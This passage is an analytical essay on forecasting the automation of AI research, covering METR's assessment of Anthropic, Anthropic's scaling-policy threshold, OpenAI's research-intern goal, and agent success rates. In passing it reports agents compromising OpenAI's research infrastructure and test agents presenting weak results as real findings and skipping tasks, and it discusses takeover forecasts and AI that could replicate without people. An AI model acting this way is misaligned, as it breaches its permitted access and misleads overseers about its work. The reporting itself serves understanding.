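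They also gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's findings concern only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI will automate its own research but expect progress in other fields to wait for data from those fields, so METR's report gives them no reason to change their minds about those fields. This is a good objection to the TED-AI forecast, but it doesn't apply to the Automated Coder, since coding for AI research is part of what METR was studying.

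Other reactions in November concerned different events. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, while Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. Christiano sounds much more alarmed, but because superintelligence and a takeover are different milestones, the dates alone don't show how far apart their expectations about AI progress are.

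### What a slowdown would change

Since August, the AI Futures Project has assumed in all its dates that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. Greenblatt's dates take ordinary regulation into account, but mostly not an aggressive attempt to slow AI down.

A panel of forecasters from the Swift Centre gave a 19% chance that deliberate pacing, voluntary or compulsory, would delay TED-AI by a year or more, according to Oscar in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*. Oscar combined their answers with the November forecasts and found that the median dates moved back by 7 to 9 months, about twice the effect of raising the Automated Coder's threshold from 20x to 32x. The calculation assumes that pacing is equally likely on short and long timelines. The result could be quite different if governments or companies intervene only once AI becomes alarming,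 or don't have time to intervene when progress is very fast.

Some slowdowns have little effect. Anthropic announced in late November that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, while smaller-scale research continued. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) called the plans a step in the right direction but urged a pause in AI R&D as soon as possible. In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

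### Would anyone notice?

A reader of the spring update asked how anyone would know that the Automated Coder had arrived, since a company may never clearly prefer losing its programmers to losing its AI. This is a problem for Cotra's test too, because companies can keep both their programmers and their AI.

Layoffs would be poor evidence that the milestone has been reached. A company might dismiss programmers because it was short of money, or keep them after the milestone because they also have good research taste. Spending is also weak evidence, because a company could spend more on AI than on programmers and still be unable to manage without the programmers. The refusal of METR's potential participants to work without AI is evidence only about the effect of losing the AI. To learn the effect of losing the programmers, a company would have to let agents build and maintain software for months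 without help.

Uplift can't replace that test. The same reader asked whether AI might make programming 10 or 100 times as fast while remaining unable to do some essential part of it. In that case, the uplift method would date the Automated Coder to the month uplift passed 20x, even though the work would still stop if the programmers were fired.

Halstead suggests one such obstacle, which he calls "epistemics and alignment". Roughly, an AI might be a brilliant programmer but a poor judge of its own work, or might not reliably do what people asked. Greenblatt ran into both problems when he tried to automate safety research. Claude Opus 4.5 often skipped large parts of a task, which he partly fixed by improving the prompts and the software that coordinated the agents. His biggest remaining problem was that the agents made bad choices and mistook poor work for good work. If these weaknesses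 shrink more slowly than technical skill improves, they could slow the growth of uplift before it reaches 20x, and Halstead's later date for the Automated Coder would look more reasonable than Kokotajlo's.

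## Anthropic's threshold: doubling the pace of progress

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a milestone based on how fast the company's AI is improving. The current version, 3.4, took effect on July 8, 2026. The threshold concerns AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large teams of top researchers in fields such as weapons, energy, robotics and AI itself, where fast progress could upset the balance of power between countries. For now, Anthropic tests for this only in AI R&D.

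Either of two developments would be enough to cross the threshold:

- Anthropic's models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress shows "dramatic acceleration", probably because AI has automated some of the research.

The second route requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in AI's overall capabilities. It compares that rate with both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three model generations. Automation, as opposed to extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

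Doubling the rate means fitting two years of baseline progress into one. Because yearly gains multiply, this squares the annual improvement. In the policy's example, a company normally gets 3x from more computing power and 3x from better algorithms each year, or 9x in total. At double the rate, it would get 81x.

METR calls this an "early warning threshold", a phrase that doesn't appear in the policy. The policy has no separate, lower warning level, although Anthropic writes that adding one may be sensible. A model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", and an outside reviewer must then see the private version of any heavily redacted risk report that covers it. If Anthropic also has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it commits to delaying development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. Most of its other responses are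 plans it hopes to carry out, such as keeping logs of all critical AI development and having AI search them for security threats.

### How the definition changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly an AI's ability to copy itself and keep running without help, but none for AI R&D. In October 2024 Anthropic reduced the replication threshold to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, and added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 it split the AI development threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research work and a higher one for dramatically accelerating AI development.

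Anthropic quantified the higher level using its estimate that the effective training compute of the world's most capable model had grown about 35x a year between early 2018 and early 2024. Two years of that growth in one year would be 35², or roughly 1,000x. The current policy's example uses a baseline of 9x a year, so doubling the rate means only 81x. Measured against the old baseline, 81x a year is log(81)/log(35), or about 1.24 times the normal pace. The 9x is an illustration, not Anthropic's measured baseline, but it shows how much the threshold depends on which years count as normal.

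Anthropic first had trouble assessing the lower level, which was full automation of entry-level research. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but added that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no entry-level test, and to meet its threshold, AI must be able to replace the entire research staff.

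Two later edits changed what has to double. The February rewrite referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either progress in AI capabilities or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities, which is a much higher bar than doubling productivity. In the simple model from Cotra's test, where progress on methods grows with the square root of research labour, doubling productivity makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, and doubling progress takes four times the labour.

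The July edit addresses a case that had come up in discussion, in which progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI, but AI restores the old pace. Although AI has then doubled the pace from what it would have been without AI, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the trend might continue rather than accelerate. Anthropic wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI in a loop), and it admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

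### From "not yet" to "met" in three months

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its models up to July 15, when the new wording was a week old. The public version says AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In it, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2.

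METR, which had access to the private report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. A year at 1.97 times the old pace brings only about 11 days' less progress than a year at exactly 2, so "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed it.

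Anthropic then changed its public position within weeks, in the documents for its planned stock market listing. On October 26, it warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On November 2, it added that this had already occurred, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

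The day before, Anthropic had said in the system card (the safety documentation) for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it didn't think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card assesses one model and the filing covers where the company expects its research to go.

A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores reflect research that has already happened. If progress suddenly doubled in speed, average growth over the past year would be only 1.5 times the old rate after six months and would take a full year to double, so a company that waited for the average to double would respond late.

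However, the policy doesn't specify how far ahead Anthropic may look. A company could declare the threshold met today because it expected the pace of progress to double in 2030, or wait for more data if it wanted to avoid the declaration. The filing doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them or when. Outsiders can't check the forecasts either, since Anthropic didn't let METR share the ones METR saw. November 10 is therefore the date Anthropic decided the threshold was met, which could be months before or after the pace doubles.

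### METR's assessment of the pace

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days before Anthropic's announcement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free AI tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

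Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, explaining that the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

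METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the AECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

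Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. The last column of this table converts each factor into how many months of progress at the old pace fit into a year:

| Measurement | Pace relative to baseline | Months of old progress per year |
|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 23 |
| 95% confidence interval for that figure | 1.5 to 2.8 | 18 to 34 |
| Range across analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 | 13 to 35 |
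| Models from all developers included | 1.4 | 17 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 | 24 |

So the same company in the same month can be well below the threshold or well above it. METR offers two possible explanations for the low figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the growth since then. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which could make score comparisons across companies misleading.

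The estimate also depends on which of Anthropic's own models are included. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that with only the public models, one can argue that there was a single jump when Mythos arrived and that the pace is otherwise unchanged. A single jump would raise the average for a while but give little reason to expect the further acceleration that the policy also requires. That argument is hard to defend once the internal models are included. Adding the most recent of them raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in the system card for a Claude Haiku model. The system card for Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, had given at least 1.5.

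An average since October 2025 can also hide how fast Anthropic was progressing by the end of the period. If the pace had risen steadily over the year from the old level to 2.8 times that level, it would have averaged 1.9 times the old level, despite having doubled more than five months before the year ended. If it had instead jumped to 1.9 times the old level at the start and stayed there, the average would be the same, but the pace would never have doubled.

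### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but said this was substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. It was less sure about late 2025, when factors other than AI probably played a larger part. Anthropic's August report attributed the 2025 speedup mainly to factors other than AI, but called AI a key factor in the faster trends that continued into July.

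The remaining 20% creates a problem for one of the policy's two baselines. Read literally, the first baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect *today* without significant help from AI. If overall progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would still be 1.2 times as fast as before, so the actual pace is only 1.67 times this baseline (2/1.2). With AI's share still at 80%, overall progress would have to reach about 2.67 times the old pace to be double what Anthropic could manage without AI. If the baseline is instead the old pace, doubling that pace is enough.

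Cotra read the policy the second way and wrote, the day after METR published, that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. That goes further than Anthropic's announcement, which relied on expected progress. Cotra didn't take part in METR's assessment or see the unredacted report. I think the public figures are compatible with either reading, and the evidence that could decide between them is mostly redacted.

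Much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and progress on messier work may not have doubled. However, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If the pace keeps rising, these differences between baselines will soon no longer affect whether Anthropic has passed the twofold threshold.

### Twice as fast, but still dependent on people

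Anthropic's two tests for the threshold measure different things, and in November they gave opposite results. Anthropic announced that it had met the acceleration test, while the Mythos 5.2 system card said the model didn't seem close to replacing the company's research staff.

Progress can double while people remain essential, as in the ten-stage project when AI can't do the last stage at all. A company in that position would cross Anthropic's threshold long before Cotra's.

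A company could also reach Cotra's milestone before Anthropic's, as it would in the square-root model, where hours of AI labour simply add to hours of human labour. Doubling the pace of progress in this model takes four times the original labour, so AI supplies three quarters of the total, and removing the people slows progress by only 13%. AI passes Cotra's 25% test earlier, when it supplies 56% of the labour and progress is about 1.5 times as fast as with people alone.

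Anthropic's experience fits the first picture better. If AI labour just added to human labour, the 1.7x speedup that the AI Futures Project attributed to AI would mean AI was doing nearly twice as much research as the entire staff could do alone. AI would then be able to replace the staff, and Anthropic judges that AI isn't close to that. More likely, AI has made some parts of the research very fast, and people still do the parts that AI can't. In April, Anthropic similarly described the acceleration as concentrated in carrying out engineering work, not in research judgement.

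A safety policy that checks only for full replacement could therefore miss a dangerous speedup. Anthropic argued in its February 2026 risk report that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating R&D was very low. In a review that May, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation. METR also found that a survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

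METR still agreed with the conclusion about Opus 4.6, but mainly because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release. The criticism of the argument looks stronger now than it did in May, because within six months Anthropic had crossed its threshold through acceleration alone, while full replacement was apparently still some way off.

### What eight times as much code implies

Another way to estimate the speedup starts from the code researchers produce instead of from benchmarks. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher, used this figure to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which a researcher's total output has grown. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and conclusion.

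In the simplest version, research output depends on code and on everything else a researcher does, such as thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. If coding took up a share *β* of researchers' time before AI, and code output has since grown by a factor *M*, then

uplift = *M*^*β*

Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time and that AI doesn't help with anything else. When *M* is 8, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

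This formula assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. Perhaps extra code is nearly useless unless researchers also do more thinking, or perhaps they can replace careful thought by running many more experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which is low when the two kinds of work need each other and high when one can stand in for the other. Surprisingly, it makes little difference here:

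| Elasticity of substitution | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |

If code and other work depend on each other, researchers shift time from coding to other work as coding gets faster, so producing 8 times as much code requires each hour of coding to become about 23 times as productive. If code can replace other work, they spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speedup per hour gives the same 8x. The two effects nearly cancel out, partly by luck, because 8 is close to *e*² (about 7.4), where the first-order effect of the elasticity disappears.

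The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time that coding used to take, which Kwa keeps at 50% throughout while admitting substantial uncertainty. The simple formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if that share was 30% and 4.3 if it was 70%. The uplift stays above 2 only if coding took at least a third of researchers' time.

Not all code is equally valuable either. If AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write more lines to do the same job. In a METR experiment in early 2025, developers who could use AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. With a middle value of 1.83, the real increase in code is 4.4x and uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also be writing a lot of code they would never have bothered with before, such as an elaborate chart of a project's tasks, or writing code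 because it has become fun. After accounting for all this, Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5.

An uplift of 2.5 doesn't meet Anthropic's threshold, because research also needs computing power. In *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, Linch (2026) compares this to the Manhattan Project, whose physicists would not have built the bomb in half the time by thinking twice as fast. Kwa borrows a formula from Greenblatt in which the speed of R&D grows with labour to the power 0.55. Under this formula, an uplift of 2.5 makes R&D about 1.7 times as fast, and doubling its speed takes an uplift of about 3.5.

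That is close to the 1.7x that Lifland and colleagues later derived from METR's assessment, although the two calculations use different data and cover slightly different periods. The agreement is encouraging, but I wouldn't rely on it heavily, because Kwa's figure changes a lot with the share of time spent coding. It does help explain how Anthropic could say in April that it was well short of a doubling while its researchers were producing several times as much code as before.

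### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Other companies use the same kinds of test with different thresholds. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has one level for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress compared with historical rates, and another for AI that can fully automate the work of any team at Google focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. A single team is smaller than Anthropic's entire research staff, but the word "any" makes the test harder, because the AI must be able to automate the work of whichever team is chosen.

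OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has two levels. AI reaches the lower one, called High, when its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant. If each assistant counted as one more researcher, labour would double and the square-root model would give a speedup of only 1.4x.

The higher level, Critical, requires either a superhuman research-scientist agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. In the same model of research progress, a fivefold speedup would take 25 times the labour, while Anthropic's doubling would take four times. If AI's contribution to research labour doubled every six months, the 5x threshold would be reached about 18 months after the 2x threshold.

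## OpenAI's research intern and tests of agents working alone

OpenAI also has two goals with deadlines for automating its own research, separate from its safety thresholds. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced both in October 2025. The first was an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026, and the second was a stronger AI researcher by March 2028 (Jungco, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*). On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met the first goal.

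The announcement, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), defines a research intern as an AI system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI describes the 2028 goal more loosely, as an automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI behave as people intend). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described something more ambitious, "a whole research lab in a data center", according to Heaven (2026), *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*.

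These two descriptions of the 2028 goal could refer to milestones years apart. If research would still stop without the supervisors, AI would not even have reached adequacy, the point at which it makes some progress alone. A whole lab in a data center sounds closer to parity, which in April Cotra expected around 2030.

The 2028 date is also conditional. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to safely reach AI that fully improves itself, and that it would slow down or stop if it couldn't make its systems safe enough. This summer, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted its Astra model to more secure environments. Within a week, the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the workloads OpenAI analysed, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Slowing one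 model may therefore do little to delay a milestone that any model can reach.

### What counts as an intern

The words "well-defined" probably do the most to make the first goal easier, because they mean somebody else has already decided which question is worth asking and what would count as an answer. Those decisions are a large part of a research scientist's job. "Under human direction" lets a person correct the system as often as necessary, so a company can meet the goal whatever its human-removal slowdown is. "A few days" is a demanding length, but "can carry out" sets no success rate, so a system that completes only one three-day task in six arguably qualifies.

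Gear Live (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. OpenAI did choose the length of the tasks before seeing the results, because Heaven had already reported in March that the intern would handle work of a few days. But Heaven's article called the intern "autonomous", a word that is missing from the September definition. An intern can work autonomously on a task that somebody else has set, so OpenAI may have meant the same thing both times. Still, the definition is loose enough that OpenAI could have announced success some months earlier or later and nobody could have proved it wrong.

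OpenAI's account is more believable because it includes unflattering figures. In the six months before the announcement, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. These tasks are shorter than the few days in the definition.

### What 3.1 agent-workdays measures

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running, so a researcher who runs four agents for eight hours uses four agent-workdays. The count includes subagents that other agents start.

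The figure measures how long agents run, not how much they accomplish. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless idea adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours solving the problem. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast and gave them the same work, the figure would halve. "Researcher" also covers everyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

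The figure rose further, to 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher in October, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which covers a follow-up that OpenAI published on November 18. If OpenAI counted the same way both times, running time grew by more than 80% in about two months. Over the same period, the median researcher's daily use of agents rose from over $600 to $2,400 at the prices OpenAI charges customers.

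Such numbers can make AI seem closer to replacing researchers than it is. The simple model from Cotra's test adds hours of AI labor to hours of human labor. In that model, OpenAI could dismiss its whole research staff and lose only a quarter of its pace once AI supplied 56% of the labor, or about 1.3 workdays for each human workday. At 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher, AI would meet this 25% threshold if each agent-workday were worth only 23% of a human workday. Nobody at OpenAI suggests that the company could dismiss its researchers and lose so little. People there still set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and more hours of coding can't replace that.

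In a more informative survey question from the follow-up, OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically trade for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If 60 people with agents do as much work as 100 without them, the agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive, which is very close to Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for all AI R&D labor. At parity, a team would be willing to give up everyone to keep the agents, so the median respondent seems to think OpenAI is well short of it. The answer is imprecise, since people may be reluctant to trade away colleagues, and a team's first 40% is probably easier to lose than its last.

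### Which work the agents do

OpenAI used a classification of AI research from Epoch AI, a research group, to sort the text that its agents produce. The classification has six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running experiments, analysing them and communicating the results. In January, most of the agents' output was code for research and infrastructure. By August, every category had grown, especially technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the output.

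That small share is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI measured it in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, and good planning needs few of them. A decision to abandon a project fits in one sentence, while the code for a single experiment can run to thousands of lines. Human researchers also write far more code than plans. OpenAI's direct statement that people set the priorities is better evidence that agents don't set them.

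The interviews in the follow-up support the same conclusion, though it may not hold for long. Researchers criticized the agents' judgment and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people's advantage in ideas would last.

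Agents have taken over some work that colleagues used to do for one another. Several OpenAI teams held office hours where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. OpenAI's researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but its computing power had grown too, so agents may account for only part of the increase.

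### How often agents succeed without help

The follow-up also estimates how often agents complete delegated tasks without anyone stepping in:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These figures give a rough check on the intern's "few days". The estimate assumes that success falls with the logarithm of task length along a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that METR uses for time horizons, and treats the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours. On these assumptions, agents would have succeeded half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October, with that length doubling every five months. In October they would have completed about one in six tasks of three working days.

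At that pace, agents would complete half of all three-day tasks without help in about March 2028. OpenAI hopes to have its automated researcher by then, a later goal than the intern. The match is a coincidence, and a curve through two points can't support a precise date. But the estimate shows how much the intern goal depends on human help and on the success rate, which OpenAI hasn't specified. Requiring 50% success without help would make the date about a year and a half later.

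The measurements also have weaknesses. An AI classifier judged whether tasks in the September data had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably favors work whose results are easy to check. The Rundown AI adds that the mix of tasks changed, so part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

These internal figures are far below estimates based on benchmarks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that time horizons at 80% reliability estimated from METR's data and models' benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if time horizons double every four months. Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's trend are badly wrong.

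That conclusion is too strong. Researchers give agents vague instructions and tasks that depend on a lot of unwritten knowledge, while benchmark tasks come with everything needed to complete them. The internal figures therefore measure how well agents work without that knowledge as well as how capable they are. If the gap between internal and benchmark results stays at a constant factor, it delays the forecast date but doesn't change the trend. Naam does find that OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted. That would be a more serious problem for the forecasts, but four months is a short period for judging a trend.

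### Giving agents a whole research question

OpenAI's data come from agents working alongside people. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent working alone for six days. They gave it the main question of an unpublished AI paper, so it couldn't look up the answer, and asked it to write its own paper, good enough for a top conference. The researchers who had written the original graded the result.

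The study covered two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 in model credit, additional credit for computing power, its own virtual machine and web access. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on NeurIPS's six-point scale for overall quality. They did best on originality, scoring 3 and 2 out of 4.

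The agents understood the questions and proposed directions similar to the human researchers'. They then tested their ideas on small or made-up datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They also stopped with hours left and less than half of the model credit spent, so a longer deadline alone would probably not have prevented their failure.

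The agents had good warning that their papers were poor. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and their own reviews never recommended acceptance. Many of the criticisms matched those human graders made later, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced nearly all the same failures.

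Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI's work. They might also have preferred their own approach. But the scores were so low that bias is unlikely to have changed the verdict. The conference standard may be a bigger problem for judging whether the agents' research is adequate. The original researchers had worked on their questions for months, and many competent people would also fail to write a top paper in six days. Failing to reach that standard doesn't show that agents working alone would contribute nothing to AI progress.

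Ordinary peer review is a poor test, though it would have been less work. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and report only the accepted ones. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, submitting 20 gives an 88% chance of at least one acceptance.

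This also matters for the survey milestones. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 estimated that AI was 19 years away from producing a conference paper. In 2025, a company called Intology reported that the language-processing conference ACL had accepted work by its system Zochi, although people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers. On a loose reading of the milestone, AI met it about 17 years early. A year later, however, agents still couldn't satisfy people who knew the subject well.

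### Improving a fixed score

Agents have done much better when a program can score the result. Kirgis and colleagues list three such experiments from 2026 in which agents beat human experts. A team at Prime Intellect had agents search through ways of training a small language model, and scored them on training speed and model quality. Wen and colleagues had agents work in parallel to improve the training of a stronger model under a weaker one's supervision. A team at Weco had agents improve the tools and instructions of an automated system for running experiments, and kept the changes that scored better on separate benchmarks.

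People had set the measure of success in each of these experiments, and the score showed which changes had worked. The agents working on the two unpublished questions had no such score to help them decide which hypotheses to test or when to start again. A forecaster who uses scored tasks to date the automation of research will therefore arrive at a much earlier date than one who waits for human graders to accept a paper.

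### Why longer tasks are hard to measure

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November capability update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), warns that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than its old ones, and more open-ended work.

AI continued to improve exponentially on some tasks but was weaker on those where judgment mattered, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so this failure is more direct evidence that models are not adequate for that work than a short time horizon would be.

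METR has to time people on its tasks, which becomes expensive as the tasks get longer. Timing three people on each of 50 one-month tasks would take 150 months of expert work. Cotra noted in March that METR often had to guess how long a person would need for its longest tasks.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make time horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If time horizons double every four months, that error would shift the date when AI reaches a given horizon by almost five months either way. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR's method ignores, lengthens the horizons by 28 to 47%, or about two months of progress.

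The doubling time could also be biased if METR used stronger people on harder tasks. These people would have finished sooner than typical experts, making the long tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

### From days to months

Even perfect measurements of short tasks would leave open what agents could do over months, because mistakes accumulate. Suppose a project has ten steps, and an agent gets each one right 35% of the time, its October success rate at OpenAI on tasks of four to eight hours. When it notices a failure it tries again, and a failure it misses ruins the project. If it catches a share *q* of its failures, the chance that an accepted step is right is

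0.35 / (0.35 + 0.65 × (1 − *q*))

and the whole project works only if all ten steps are right:

| Share of failures caught | Chance that the project works | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.003% | 10 |
| 50% | 0.1% | 15 |
| 90% | 18% | 24 |
| 99% | 83% | 28 |
| All | 100% | 29 |

With perfect checking, a low success rate therefore only means about three times as many attempts. The important factor is how well agents check their own work, which short tests measure poorly. Over ten steps, an agent that catches 99% of its failures has an 83% chance of success, and one that catches 99.9% has a 98% chance. Over a hundred steps, their chances fall to 16% and 83%.

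Errors can spread even in mathematics, where checking is unusually reliable. On October 6, OpenAI released results from an internal model, including formal versions of many proofs. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined one argument and other work that depended on it. A flawed conclusion about a training method could instead take months to show up, after many later experiments had relied on it.

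The calculation is partly too pessimistic, because research can succeed despite many failed ideas and a benchmark can catch a bad change before it does damage. It is also partly too optimistic, because it counts every new attempt as an independent chance of success. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested knew about many of their failures but kept producing much the same paper.

In April, Cotra guessed that AI research probably hadn't reached adequacy, and the two rejected papers fit that guess. But agents can already beat human experts at improving a fixed score. If the people at an AI company left tomorrow, agents would almost certainly keep finding improvements of this kind for a while. They would fall short of adequacy only if those improvements ran out before the agents found anything new to work on.

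The evidence for adequacy has strengthened since the spring, mainly because Codex helped generate insights for GPT-6.2 Astra and OpenAI's agents now finish more of their tasks without help. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled adds little to this evidence, because people were still directing that research. Even in Kirgis and colleagues' study, people chose the questions and set a deadline of only six days.

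A company could learn more by giving agents one research group's computing power for three months, with nobody to answer questions or set new goals, and comparing the results with those of a similar group. The comparison would cost much less than dismissing everyone. However, the models used might be out of date by the end. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Opus 4.6 only two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

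## Self-sufficient AI: surviving without people

Even if AI took over all the research at an AI company, people would still run its data centres, make its chips and generate its electricity. Cotra's milestone of self-sufficient AI requires AI to be able to do that work too. In Planned Obsolescence, she defines it as a set of AI systems and the infrastructure that keeps them running, such that if every human suddenly died, "the AIs could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely", subject only to hard physical limits.

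### What survival requires

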